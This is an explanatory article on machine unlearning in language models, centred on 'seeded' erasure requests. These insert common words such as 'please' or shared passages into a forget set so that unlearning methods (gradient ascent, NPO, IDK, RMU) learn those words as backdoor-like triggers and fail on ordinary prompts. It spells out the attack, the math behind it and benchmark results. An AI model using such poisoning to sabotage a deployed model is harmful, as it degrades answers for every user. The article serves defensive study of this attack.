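# Erasure requests seeded with common text: how they damage language models and how to handle them

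## What an erasure request asks of a model provider

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first worked on image classifiers and later on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. Much of the interest comes from erasure requests, which demand that a provider (the company that trains a model and offers it to the public) remove the influence of given data from the model.

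Anyone can send an erasure request in bad faith. The requester may take a document that really is their own and insert ordinary words many times, or add passages that thousands of other documents share. If the provider makes the model forget the whole document, the model may then fail on everyday prompts that contain the same text. A request prepared this way is a seeded request.

### Why people ask, and why providers do not simply retrain

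Language models memorise parts of their training data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives social security numbers and passages from the Harry Potter novels as examples of what a model might reproduce. These examples match the two main motives for erasure, privacy and copyright.

The best-known legal basis for requests to erase personal data is Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, summarises it as a right to demand deletion when the data are no longer necessary, when someone processed them unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent. Because the right has conditions, a provider may have grounds to refuse. California has a comparable law, and in May 2026 the Delhi High Court held that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to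 privacy. That case concerned online court records, but *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) reported that it immediately raised the question of whether AI companies must erase what their models have absorbed. On copyright, the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles. Companies that license data under contract may also want it removed when the contract ends.

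A provider can honor an erasure request by deleting the document and retraining the model on everything else. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearn and Burn* that this requires the provider to keep a full copy of the training data and pay for a second full training run. An IBM explainer in Indonesian, *Mengajar model bahasa besar untuk “melupakan” konten yang tidak diinginkan*, says retraining takes months and costs millions of dollars. A provider with a steady flow of requests would have to do it repeatedly. Another exact method, SISA, reduces the retraining by splitting the training data into parts and saving intermediate copies of the model, so that a deletion affects only some of the work. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), its overhead is still prohibitive for large language models, so providers are left with approximate methods.

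### What the provider actually does to the model

The text that the provider wants the model to forget is the forget set. The ideal result is easy to state: the model that would have come out of training on everything except the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, turn this into a definition. Training involves chance, so they compare the spread of models that unlearning produces with the spread that retraining would produce, and they require that

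$$\text{Dist}(\text{unlearned model}, \text{retrained model}) \le \tau$$

where Dist is some chosen measure of distance and τ is the tolerance. With exact unlearning the two spreads are identical.

Yoon and colleagues argue that most work described as unlearning in language models should not be called that. Training a model to refuse questions about a topic, or making a particular sentence less likely, changes its output but does not show that the data no longer influences the model. Their example is a model trained on unlicensed mathematical solutions. The provider could stop it from answering those exact problems, but it might still use the skill it gained from the solutions to solve similar ones. The complaint is fair, but researchers who test seeded requests call all of these methods unlearning, so the wider sense is hard to avoid.

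In practice the provider fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training for a short while on a small amount of chosen text. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, the study that supplies most of the direct evidence on seeded requests, write the general objective as a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

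Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The forget loss falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the forget set. The retain loss falls as the model does better on the retain set, the text that the provider uses during unlearning to preserve the model's other abilities. A larger λ better preserves those abilities but leaves less room for forgetting. In formal definitions, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, but in practice it is a small sample. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) warn in *RWKU* that a sample that differs from the full corpus can itself affect performance.

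The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the model's error in predicting the next word, and gradient ascent raises that error on the forget set by reversing the sign of the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent used alone quickly reduced the model's general usefulness to zero, after which the model produced gibberish, because the loss has no built-in stopping point. Three refinements matter for seeded requests.

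Gradient difference (GD) adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent on the forget set. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) draw one random retain example for each forget example, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the request, not the size of the original corpus.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) starts with the same push and lets it fade. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it; differentiating the NPO loss shows that it scales each gradient ascent step by

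$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

which equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely (β is a positive setting, and as it approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent). Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that this slows the slide towards collapse exponentially.

In "I don't know" training (IDK), the provider pairs each question in the forget set with a statement of ignorance, then trains on those pairs and the retain set in the ordinary way, without reversing the error. Maini and colleagues wrote a hundred variants of the statement. Yoon and colleagues classify IDK as refusal.

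All three methods use the forget set as given, without separating the words that carry the private information from the common words around them, and seeded requests exploit this.

### The two benchmarks

Researchers test these methods mainly on artificial tasks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed. It consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Because the authors are invented, no model has been trained on them before. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). They measure how far the damage spreads by asking the model about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts.

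TOFU also shows that even honest requests do harm. Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including GD and a form of IDK. When they removed 1% of the data, a statistical test could still easily distinguish the resulting models from one never trained on the forgotten authors. When they removed more, general performance fell severely. In one run with GD on a model of 7 billion parameters, scores dropped sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. Any measurement of the damage from a seeded request has to allow for this, because a clean document would also have caused some of the loss.

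RWKU covers 200 real celebrities, whom Jin and colleagues chose by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. They wrote 13,131 probes to check whether a model retains information about these people, and 11,379 about neighbouring facts that it should keep. In the original design, the experimenter receives only a name, with no forget set or retain set, and uses the model to generate text about the person as the forget set. Jin and colleagues chose this design because feeding sensitive documents back into the model risks leaking them a second time, and because a model's information about a person may come from many documents that nobody could track down. RWKU has no retrained model to compare against, so Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of suppression. Ren and colleagues use it for running prose and TOFU for questions and answers.

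### Who supplies the text and who runs the algorithm

In both benchmarks, the researchers, rather than a requester, choose what the model should forget, and they know exactly where the information came from. A public service would work more like the workflow in the *SoK* survey, in which a developer releases a model, people who suspect that their data went into it submit requests, and the developer performs the unlearning and releases an updated version. Everyone gets the updated version, so one person's document affects every other user of the model.

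*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* specifies what the requester and the provider each control. The requester supplies the forget set but has no say over the algorithm. The provider chooses and runs the algorithm, may filter the submitted text first, and may fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards. Despite the provider's control over the process, the requester chooses the one input that the forget loss depends on.

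An erasure request is also an input that the provider may not have checked. The provider may not have established that the text is private, that the requester holds the copyright, or that the model ever trained on it. Huang and colleagues point out that unlearning methods in general assume the last of these. The mathematics treats the forget set as a subset of the training data, and researchers rarely study what happens when it is not. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, which covered image classifiers but not language models, forget sets of subtly altered pictures reduced one model's test accuracy to 3.6%. Checking whether a language model trained on a text is also hard, because training corpora run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, as Maini and colleagues note, finding out what they contain is laborious.

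Maini and colleagues imagined the typical requester as a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, and they expected people to use the right to be forgotten only for documents that are rare in the training data. They argued that if someone appears only a few times, there is reason to hope that a model can forget that person without wider harm. Their argument is sensible for the person's name and history, but it applies less well to the rest of the document, since even an obscure biography consists largely of common words.

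### Two ways to seed a request

An attacker can seed a request by using common words more often. Ren and colleagues used "please" and "then". For TOFU, they put "Please tell me" before a question or "please?" after it, and for RWKU they put "Then" before a sentence. They rewrote each item with a probability of 0.33. The rewritten text reads naturally and keeps the same facts. This attack requires no access to the model and no technical skill, whereas the attack on image classifiers requires either access to the model's internal workings or repeated queries to measure its errors.

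The other way to seed a request is to include whole passages that many documents share. A requester might ask the provider to remove a personal essay that reproduces a standard software licence, a much-quoted speech or a block of legal boilerplate. Ren and colleagues did not test this. For the provider, an important difference from word seeding is that honest documents often contain shared passages already. A news article may quote a statute, or a blog post may end with a copyright notice, and the author who asks for its removal means no harm.

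The retraining standard leads to the same result for both. If the provider retrained without the requester's document, the new model would still know the licence, because thousands of other copies would remain in its training data, and it would still respond normally to "please". A correct unlearning procedure therefore leaves common words and shared passages alone, even when the requester has explicitly listed them. If the model can no longer handle them, the procedure has removed more than the requester's data contributed. So a provider can decline to forget such text without denying an honest requester anything they could claim under that standard.

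### Whether any provider accepts such requests today

Huang and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that unlearning had not yet been widely deployed, so they judged the immediate risk from their attack to be low. Two years later, the large providers accept privacy requests, but these differ from requests to unlearn a document. OpenAI says on its help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* that people may be able to have certain personal information kept out of ChatGPT's responses, for instance where it is inaccurate or excessive, and directs them to a form on its privacy portal. A company can control what ChatGPT says about a person without altering the model. Anthropic also explains how to make a privacy request about personal data in its training material. No language-model provider appears to have announced a service that unlearns documents submitted by the public.

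*Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also says that companies do not retrain models that have already learned from the data, and defends this as the honest answer given how the systems work. The lawyers and policy experts whom Mishra interviewed after the Delhi ruling mostly recommended filtering the model's output and evaluating unlearning where feasible.

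Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, reports that some AI music companies say they can remove works from a model after training, but is suspicious of the claim. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the field as being in its early stages and finds no method with practical guarantees at the scale of large language models. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten something when reworded questions and strategic prompts suggest that it has not.

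Seeded requests threaten services that unlearn data on request, which providers could build but mostly have not. The law could change that. Tech Policy Press' *The right to be forgotten is dead* observes that Article 17 never defines erasure for AI models, and IAPP concedes that no enforcement action has yet tested the practice of leaving trained models as they are. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that a provider owes the requester evidence that the data's statistical trace is gone from the model's behaviour. An output filter would not supply that evidence, so a regulator who accepted this argument would push providers towards unlearning on request.

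## How common words become cues for forgetting

Gradient ascent works through a document one word at a time. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability that depends on the words before it, the prefix. (Models really work on tokens, but whole words will do for the explanation.) For a document of T words, Ren and colleagues write the loss that gradient ascent minimises as

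$$L_{\text{forget}}(x,\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the word at position t and $x_{<t}$ is its prefix. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Minimising the sum therefore makes every word of the document less likely after the words that precede it. The sum has no weights, so "the" counts as much as a surname.

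### One sentence, term by term

Ren and colleagues give the example of an invented book, *Watermelon on the Moon*, and a forget set that contains the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". After ideal unlearning, the model would fail on questions about this book but respond to the words "the author" in any other prompt as it did before. The sentence has eleven words, so the loss has eleven terms.

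| Prefix | Word that becomes less likely | Content of the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | The | nothing |
| The | author | common words only |
| The author | of | common words only |
| The author of | Watermelon | common words only |
| The author of Watermelon … | on, the, Moon | common words and part of the title |
| The author of Watermelon on the Moon … | was, born, in, 1988 | common words and the whole title |

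Three terms have a prefix made only of common words. In two of them, the next word ("author" or "of") is also common, so these terms concern ordinary English rather than the book. The term for "Watermelon" does concern the book, but its prefix is only "The author of", so whatever the model learns from that term, it learns as a response to those three words.

In the last four terms the model has read the whole title, but nothing in the loss favours tying the change to the title alone. "Born" is a likely word after "author" and "was", whatever the book. The model can make it less likely by changing how it responds to the title, to "author", to "was" or to all of them together, and the loss falls just as far in each case. The model also combines the words of a prefix into a blend of internal vectors, called a representation, and the update acts on that blend.

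Ren and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the argument establishes only what the loss permits. The retain loss can counteract this effect. If the retain set has many sentences that begin "The author of", ordinary training on them restores the usual response to those words. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this when they combined NPO with a retain loss on TOFU. The model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent, familiar sentences that contained the wrong facts. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts. TOFU is well suited to this because its retain set has the same kind of questions and answers about other authors. The retain loss does not protect a common word in this way if the word appears in the forget set but hardly ever in the retain set.

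For question-answer pairs, the loss covers only the words of the answer, and the prefix for each of those words includes the whole question. If the question contains "please", that word does not itself become less likely, but each word of the answer becomes less likely when "please" comes before it. IDK also uses the whole question as the prefix, so any word in the question can come to predict the refusal.

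### How hard each method pushes

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, work out what gradient ascent does to a single prediction. Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. If $s_v$ is the score of word v, the probability of v is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

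and the logarithm of the correct word's probability changes with the scores as follows:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(\text{correct})}{\partial s_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p(\text{correct}) & \text{if } v \text{ is the correct word} \\ -p(v) & \text{for any other word} \end{cases}$$

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the correct word in proportion to 1 − p and raises the score of every other word in proportion to that word's probability.

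At any given probability, ordinary training pushes as hard as gradient ascent but in the opposite direction, so its push fades as the model improves. A word that the model already predicts with probability 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1. Under gradient ascent, the push grows as the model forgets. It is 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, 0.5 when the probability is 0.5, and 0.9 when the probability is 0.1, and then it levels off near 1. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still produces an almost constant push, so each step can move the output by a fixed amount. Cha and colleagues add that the sequences in a forget set need different numbers of updates, but gradient ascent keeps updating all of them.

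In the example sentence, almost any title can follow "The author of", so even a model that has read about the book will give "Watermelon" a tiny probability at that point, say one in ten thousand. By the formula, the push on its score is then 0.9999 from the first step. One of the strongest early pushes in the sentence therefore falls on a term whose prefix contains only common words. Neither group of researchers measured this, and a large push on one score need not mean a large change in the model's behaviour, but the calculation doesn't support the expectation that gradient ascent will concentrate on the private part.

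With β at 1, the weight that NPO applies to each gradient ascent step simplifies to

$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

where r is again the ratio of the answer's current probability to its starting one. When the answer has become ten times less likely, r is 0.1 and the weight is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The next table follows an answer of one word that starts with a probability of 0.9.

| Current probability | r | Push under gradient ascent | NPO weight | Push under NPO |
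|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under NPO the push rises for a while and then fades. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simplified model, logistic regression, which is a yes-or-no classifier. They prove that its distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Their proof assumes that the examples in the forget set have little in common. That assumption is doubtful when many items share the same added words, and a theorem about so simple a model would not settle what a language model does anyway.

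NPO computes r from the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every word in an answer gets the same weight. If each word in a ten-word answer becomes a fifth less likely, r falls to 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, and the weight drops to 0.19, even though no single word has changed much. The weight would drop about as much if "1988" alone, or "born" alone, had become nine times less likely. The weight determines when the model has moved far enough on an answer, but not which words in the answer or the prefix cause the change. This is why NPO can delay the model's collapse and still turn a common word into a cue.

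### How one cue spoils a whole prompt

Unlearned models often respond to a cue, called an unlearning signal, by behaving as if they were ignorant of everything in the prompt. A few misplaced associations can therefore do more harm than making the model worse at continuing sentences about one book. Ren and colleagues draw here on their earlier study of what happens inside unlearned models, which found that gradient ascent and refusal training both leave the data in the model. The model then uses that data to recognise when to give a wrong answer or none.

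They illustrate the effect with a prompt that asks who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon* and then where the Eiffel Tower is. The model answers neither question, though it still has the information about the tower. They trace this to a gap in the training objective. The forget loss covers prompts that contain unlearning signals and the retain loss covers prompts without them, but neither covers prompts that contain a signal and also ask about something unrelated. The model is therefore never trained to answer the unrelated question when a signal is present.

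Thaker, Hu and colleagues tested prompts of this kind in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) by joining two TOFU questions, one about an author in the forget set and one about an author in the retain set. One prompt asked for the names of the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, who was to be forgotten, and the author born in Accra on 17 July 1953, who was to be kept. A model retrained without the forgotten authors made up an answer to the first question and named the second author correctly, as it should.

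They compared three unlearning methods after removing 10% of the authors, scoring the answer to each retain question when it was asked alone and when it was paired with a forget question. The preference method, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer, did well on retain questions alone but much worse on pairs. On the example above, it replied only that it was not sure it could help. The other method that did worse on pairs was ECO, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It uses a separate classifier to decide whether a prompt belongs to the forget set, and if so, corrupts the prompt before the model processes it. On the example, ECO made the opposite mistake and let both answers through, including the one it should have blocked. In general, though, both methods tended to treat the whole prompt as forget material and refuse.

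Gradient ascent did not fit this pattern. Its scores on the retain question were almost the same with and without the forget question, although they were lower than the other two methods' scores on retain questions alone. Ren and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that unlearning signals dominate mixed prompts, but the gradient ascent results do not support that claim. The two studies may still be compatible. Thaker and colleagues ran gradient ascent for one pass over the forget set, while Ren and colleagues made ten passes with an added retain loss, and suspect that more steps strengthen the effect on common words. A refusal also applies to the whole reply, so a method that teaches refusals is more likely to lose both answers at once. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

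Thaker and colleagues ran a second experiment that inserted only one term. They used WMDP, a benchmark for removing knowledge that could help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks, and RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal representation of forget-set text towards a random vector. To test the knowledge the model should keep, they took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general test of school and university subjects, and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget set. They left out questions worded with "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been right. The correct answer stayed the same, so the replacement should, if anything, have made the questions easier, as it generally did for the original model.

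The model unlearned with RMU lost 28% of its accuracy across MMLU and nearly 30% on college biology, leaving it close to chance. The model unlearned with a version of RMU hardened by an extra round of adversarial training scored below chance in every subject.

These tests are unusual. Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate questions for what the model should forget and what it should keep. A method can score well on such questions simply by telling the two groups apart, so they don't reveal failures on mixed prompts. A later benchmark, BLUR, is meant to expose these failures. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, it joins forget questions to unrelated retain questions and also inserts terms from the forget set into retain questions. The survey's example of overlap is a question about Botox as a treatment for migraine, which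 is ordinary medicine but involves a substance that is also relevant to biological weapons.

Unlike a common word such as "please", "SARS-CoV-2" belongs to the subject that the provider wanted the model to forget, so a user who mentions it is at least near that subject. The experiment shows that a single term can spoil the model's answer to an unrelated question, but not that a word unconnected to the subject can have this effect.

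### Forgetting as an accidental backdoor

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) explain these failures by comparing unlearning with a backdoor attack. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data, each pairing a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in a prompt.

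Unlearning has the same parts as a backdoor attack. The forget set replaces the poisoned examples, and its words are the triggers. In RMU the behaviour attached to the trigger is the random vector, and in other methods it is whatever the model does when its error on the forget set is high. The backdoor is accidental, because the text of the forget set already serves as the trigger and nobody has to design or plant one. On this view the retain set is the defence, since it trains the model to behave normally elsewhere. Dang and colleagues stress that the model gains no new malicious ability. It learns to link certain words to a scrambled internal state, and it enters that state whenever the words appear, whatever the question.

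They extend the argument from RMU to NPO and similar methods with a short calculation. Suppose one adds a small random vector v, with an average of zero and variance μ, to the representation z of a piece of forget text. On average the loss on that text becomes approximately

$$\ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and Tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the loss curves upwards around z, that sum is positive and the loss rises. Adding noise to the representation thus raises the error on the forget set, as NPO does directly. Dang and colleagues conclude that the two families of methods are effectively equivalent. The calculation supports only half of that, since it shows that noise raises the error and leaves open whether every way of raising the error acts like noise. They do offer separate experiments for the other half.

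Another result is that if a word from the forget set shifts the representation of an innocent prompt by random noise of variance η, the model's output shifts by a random amount with variance $\eta J^{\top}J$, where J measures how sensitive the output is to the representation. A word that disturbs the representation more therefore makes the answer more erratic. This fits the paper's finding that RMU models became more fragile when they were trained to push forget text towards a longer random vector.

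They repeated the "SARS-CoV-2" test on a wider range of methods, using Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and retain text from Wikipedia. KL and MSE are two ways of penalising the model for drifting from its original predictions on the retain text. Some of their results are below, as the percentage of MMLU questions answered correctly.

| Model | Ordinary questions | One wrong option replaced by "SARS-CoV-2" |
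|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| NPO with MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO with KL | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| Preference for "I don't know", with MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 |

On ordinary questions, every unlearned model scores within five points of the original, so a provider who looked only at that column would release any of them. With one inserted term, the model trained to prefer "I don't know" drops to the level of random guessing among four options. RMU lost much less accuracy here than in the experiment by Thaker and colleagues, which used the same model family and inserted term, so the size of the effect depends on the training settings. It also depends on the retain loss, judging by the two NPO rows.

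These results suggest that NPO's gentler updates do not prevent the problem. Averaged over six preference-based methods, including NPO, accuracy with the inserted term was 43% below that of the original model, compared with 23% below for three RMU-type methods. Dang and colleagues propose adding random noise during training on the retain set as a remedy.

### What repetition adds

In an honest request, the words most closely tied to the forget set are usually names and other details of the subject, so a careful user can see why a prompt that mentions them might fail. In a seeded request, the requester chooses a word to play that role, which makes the backdoor deliberate rather than accidental.

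Forgetting 10% of TOFU means forgetting 400 question-answer pairs. Ren and colleagues rewrite each question with a probability of 0.33, which adds "please" to about 132 of them. Each author's name can appear in at most 20 pairs, so "please" appears in more than six times as many pairs as any single name. The updates from all those pairs can build up on "please", which is how a polite word can compete with a name.

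The retain set makes the contrast sharper. Under GD the model sees equal numbers of forget and retain examples. Suppose "please" appears in 33% of the forget questions and 1% of the retain questions. Then about 97% of the questions with "please" during unlearning come from the forget set (33 out of every 34). A model that treated "please" as a sign to act ignorant would almost always be right during training but almost always wrong in ordinary use, since people say "please" about everything.

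The position of the added words also helps them become cues for forgetting. "Please" precedes the entire answer whether it opens or closes the question, so it is in the prefix of every term of the loss for that item. In running prose, "then" at the start of a sentence likewise precedes every other word in that sentence. A word added near the end of a passage would influence only the few terms after it.

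Once the word has become an unlearning signal, it has the same effect on a prompt as the book title or "SARS-CoV-2". The model may refuse or give a wrong answer when asked "Could you please tell me where the Eiffel Tower is?", but answer correctly when "please" is left out. Ren and colleagues found that with GD, NPO and IDK, answers to prompts containing the trigger words became much worse, while answers to other prompts changed little.

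They also tracked the model during unlearning on a seeded forget set. Performance on the private material and on prompts with trigger words began to fall at about the same point, between the 10th and 20th training steps. If the model had first learned to recognise the private text and only later spread the effect to "please", performance on the trigger prompts should have fallen later. The timing fits the hypothesis that the methods do not separate common words from private ones, although this evidence comes from the model's answers, not its internal state. It also suggests that stopping early would not solve the problem, because while the trigger words are still harmless, the model still retains the private material.

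The same analysis predicts, though nobody has tested it, that unlearning could also damage whole passages that many documents share, such as a software licence or a statute. Each word in such a passage is both a word that becomes less likely and part of the prefix for the words after it. A 1,000-word licence attached to a 200-word essay would supply five sixths of the terms in the loss. The push would start small, because a model that has seen the licence thousands of times predicts most of its words with near certainty, and at a probability of 0.99 gradient ascent pushes with a force of only 0.01. The push would grow as the words became less likely. A short unlearning run might leave the licence almost intact, but a longer one might put both the licence and its phrases in other documents at risk.

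## How much damage a small seeded request has done

Ren and colleagues tested seeded requests on two openly available models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral v0.3 (7 billion). They made each model forget the same material twice, once unchanged and once with common words added. The difference between the results measures the effect of the added words, separately from the harm that unlearning does anyway.

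### The attack and the measurements

The TOFU experiments used GD, NPO and IDK to make each model forget 5% or 10% of the question-answer pairs. About a third of the items in the forget set were reworded to include "please" (TOFU) or "then" (RWKU). The added words made up 2.13% of the tokens for TOFU and 1.12% for RWKU.

They scored every model in three ways. The forget score measures how much of the private material the model still reproduces, so lower is better. Clean utility measures how well the model answers normal prompts, and trigger utility measures how well it answers normal prompts that contain the trigger words. On TOFU, both utility scores average three equally weighted groups of questions about invented authors the model should still remember, real authors, and world facts.

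All three scores use ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. If the reference is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and the model writes "It is in Paris", the answer is right but scores only 0.5, because it matches three of the six words. A refusal would score close to 0. The scores are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but they are not percentages of correct answers.

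### Results on questions and answers

Before unlearning, Llama scored 0.940 on clean prompts and 0.926 on prompts with "please". Mistral scored 0.680 and 0.658. The table gives the scores after unlearning, averaged over five runs. "Honest" means the forget set had no added words.

| Model and method | Share forgotten | Clean, honest | Clean, seeded | Trigger, honest | Trigger, seeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
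| Llama, GD | 5% | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.662 | 0.236 |
| Llama, GD | 10% | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 |
| Llama, NPO | 5% | 0.747 | 0.777 | 0.741 | 0.552 |
| Llama, NPO | 10% | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 |
| Llama, IDK | 5% | 0.664 | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.354 |
| Llama, IDK | 10% | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 |
| Mistral, GD | 5% | 0.472 | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.183 |
| Mistral, GD | 10% | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 |
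| Mistral, NPO | 5% | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.243 |
| Mistral, NPO | 10% | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 |
| Mistral, IDK | 5% | 0.511 | 0.540 | 0.469 | 0.193 |
| Mistral, IDK | 10% | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 |

The added words lowered trigger utility in all twelve settings, by between 26% (Llama with NPO at 5%) and 98% (Mistral with NPO at 10%). In the worst case, the model reproduced almost none of the right answer when a question contained "please". Clean utility never changed by more than 0.05 and rose in eight of the twelve settings, while the forget score changed by less than 0.05. A provider who checked only that the private material was gone and that normal prompts still worked would find nothing wrong with any of these models.

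It seems odd that an attack would raise clean utility. Perhaps the model lowers the forget loss partly by reacting to "please", so its responses to other words change less. Nobody has tested this.

The damage reaches subjects that have nothing to do with the forget set. When Llama forgot 10% of the authors with GD, its score on world facts in prompts with "please" was 0.715 after an honest request and 0.136 after a seeded one. The corresponding scores on real authors were 0.853 and 0.156. Ordinary unlearning mainly damages the subjects closest to the forget set. After an honest GD request to forget 5% of the authors, Llama's clean score on the other invented authors fell from 0.992 to 0.496, while its score on world facts fell only from 0.888 to 0.766.

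With IDK the pattern is almost the reverse. When Llama forgot 10% of the authors, the added words reduced its trigger score by 43% on the retained invented authors, but by 85% on real authors and 78% on world facts. The retain set consists of questions about invented authors, so it probably protects similar questions and does little for the rest. If so, a provider who tested the model only on text like the retain set would underestimate the damage.

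Larger requests mostly did more harm. With NPO on Llama, the added words lowered trigger utility by 0.189 when the model forgot 5% of TOFU and by 0.515 when it forgot 10%. With IDK on Mistral, the drop was about the same at both sizes. Ren and colleagues suggest that larger requests do more harm because they take more training steps, but larger requests also contain about twice as many questions with "please", and they did not vary one without the other. They report only one rewriting probability, so it remains unknown how few added words would be enough to do harm.

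How much all this matters to the public depends on how often people use the trigger word. Take Llama with NPO at 10%, and suppose that one prompt in ten contains "please". Average utility over all prompts would be

$$0.9 \times 0.765 + 0.1 \times 0.217 \approx 0.710$$

after the seeded request, compared with about 0.734 after the honest one. An overall average would hardly register the attack, although polite users would get very poor answers. If half of all prompts contained the word, the average would drop to 0.491. An attacker would therefore want a word that is common in prompts but rare in the retain set, which would otherwise protect it.

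### Prose about real people

The RWKU experiment comes closer to a real request, because an individual is unlikely to ask a provider to forget 200 question-answer pairs about ten people. In each run, Ren and colleagues made the model forget one celebrity, used text about a second as the retain set, and tested the model on a third. They tested it with fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and questions worded to trip it up. They repeated this with five sets of celebrities, using only GD and NPO because IDK needs questions to pair with refusals.

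Seeding requests with the single word "Then" did less harm here than seeding with "please" did on TOFU. For Llama, trigger utility fell from 0.607 after an honest request to 0.415 after a seeded one with GD (roughly 32%), and from 0.450 to 0.382 with NPO (15%). For Mistral, it fell from 0.589 to 0.289 with GD (51%) and from 0.536 to 0.392 with NPO (27%). The published table labels the attacked rows with the abbreviation for the paper's defence, but the percentages in the text fit reading them as attack results. Clean utility moved by about 0.05 or less.

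GD was more vulnerable than NPO on both models. Ren and colleagues attribute this to GD's more aggressive updates, which is consistent with the two losses, since NPO's updates weaken as an answer becomes unlikely. On TOFU, however, NPO produced the worst result of all, so its gentler loss does not reliably protect a model. The comparison between the methods may depend on the learning rate, which differed between methods on RWKU but was the same for all three on TOFU.

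The weaker effect on RWKU has several possible causes, which the experiment does not separate. The insertion rate was about half as high, the training used lower learning rates in most settings, and "then" opened only some of the sentences in a passage. Continuous text also contains more of the subject's name and history for the model to respond to.

### Fine-tuning only part of the model

Providers often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes most of the model's parameters and trains a small added set. This takes less compute, and one might hope that a smaller change to the model would limit the damage. Ren and colleagues tried it on 10% of TOFU but did not name the model they used.

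| Method | Request | Forget score | Clean utility | Trigger utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | honest | 0.478 | 0.728 | 0.737 |
| GD | seeded | 0.354 | 0.546 | 0.093 |
| NPO | honest | 0.426 | 0.743 | 0.723 |
| NPO | seeded | 0.401 | 0.715 | 0.345 |
| IDK | honest | 0.023 | 0.814 | 0.655 |
| IDK | seeded | 0.057 | 0.825 | 0.379 |

LoRA did not help. Under GD, the seeded model scored 0.093 on ordinary questions containing "please" and 0.354 on questions about the authors it was supposed to forget, so it did worse on the questions it should still have been able to answer. NPO produced the same reversal, but a smaller one. An honest requester would gain little, since the model still reproduced a good part of the private data, while an attacker would get most of what they wanted.

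The GD rows also contain the one clear exception to the pattern that seeding has little effect on clean prompts. Clean utility fell from 0.728 to 0.546, a loss of a quarter. A provider would probably notice a loss that large if it knew how much an honest request of the same kind normally reduces utility.
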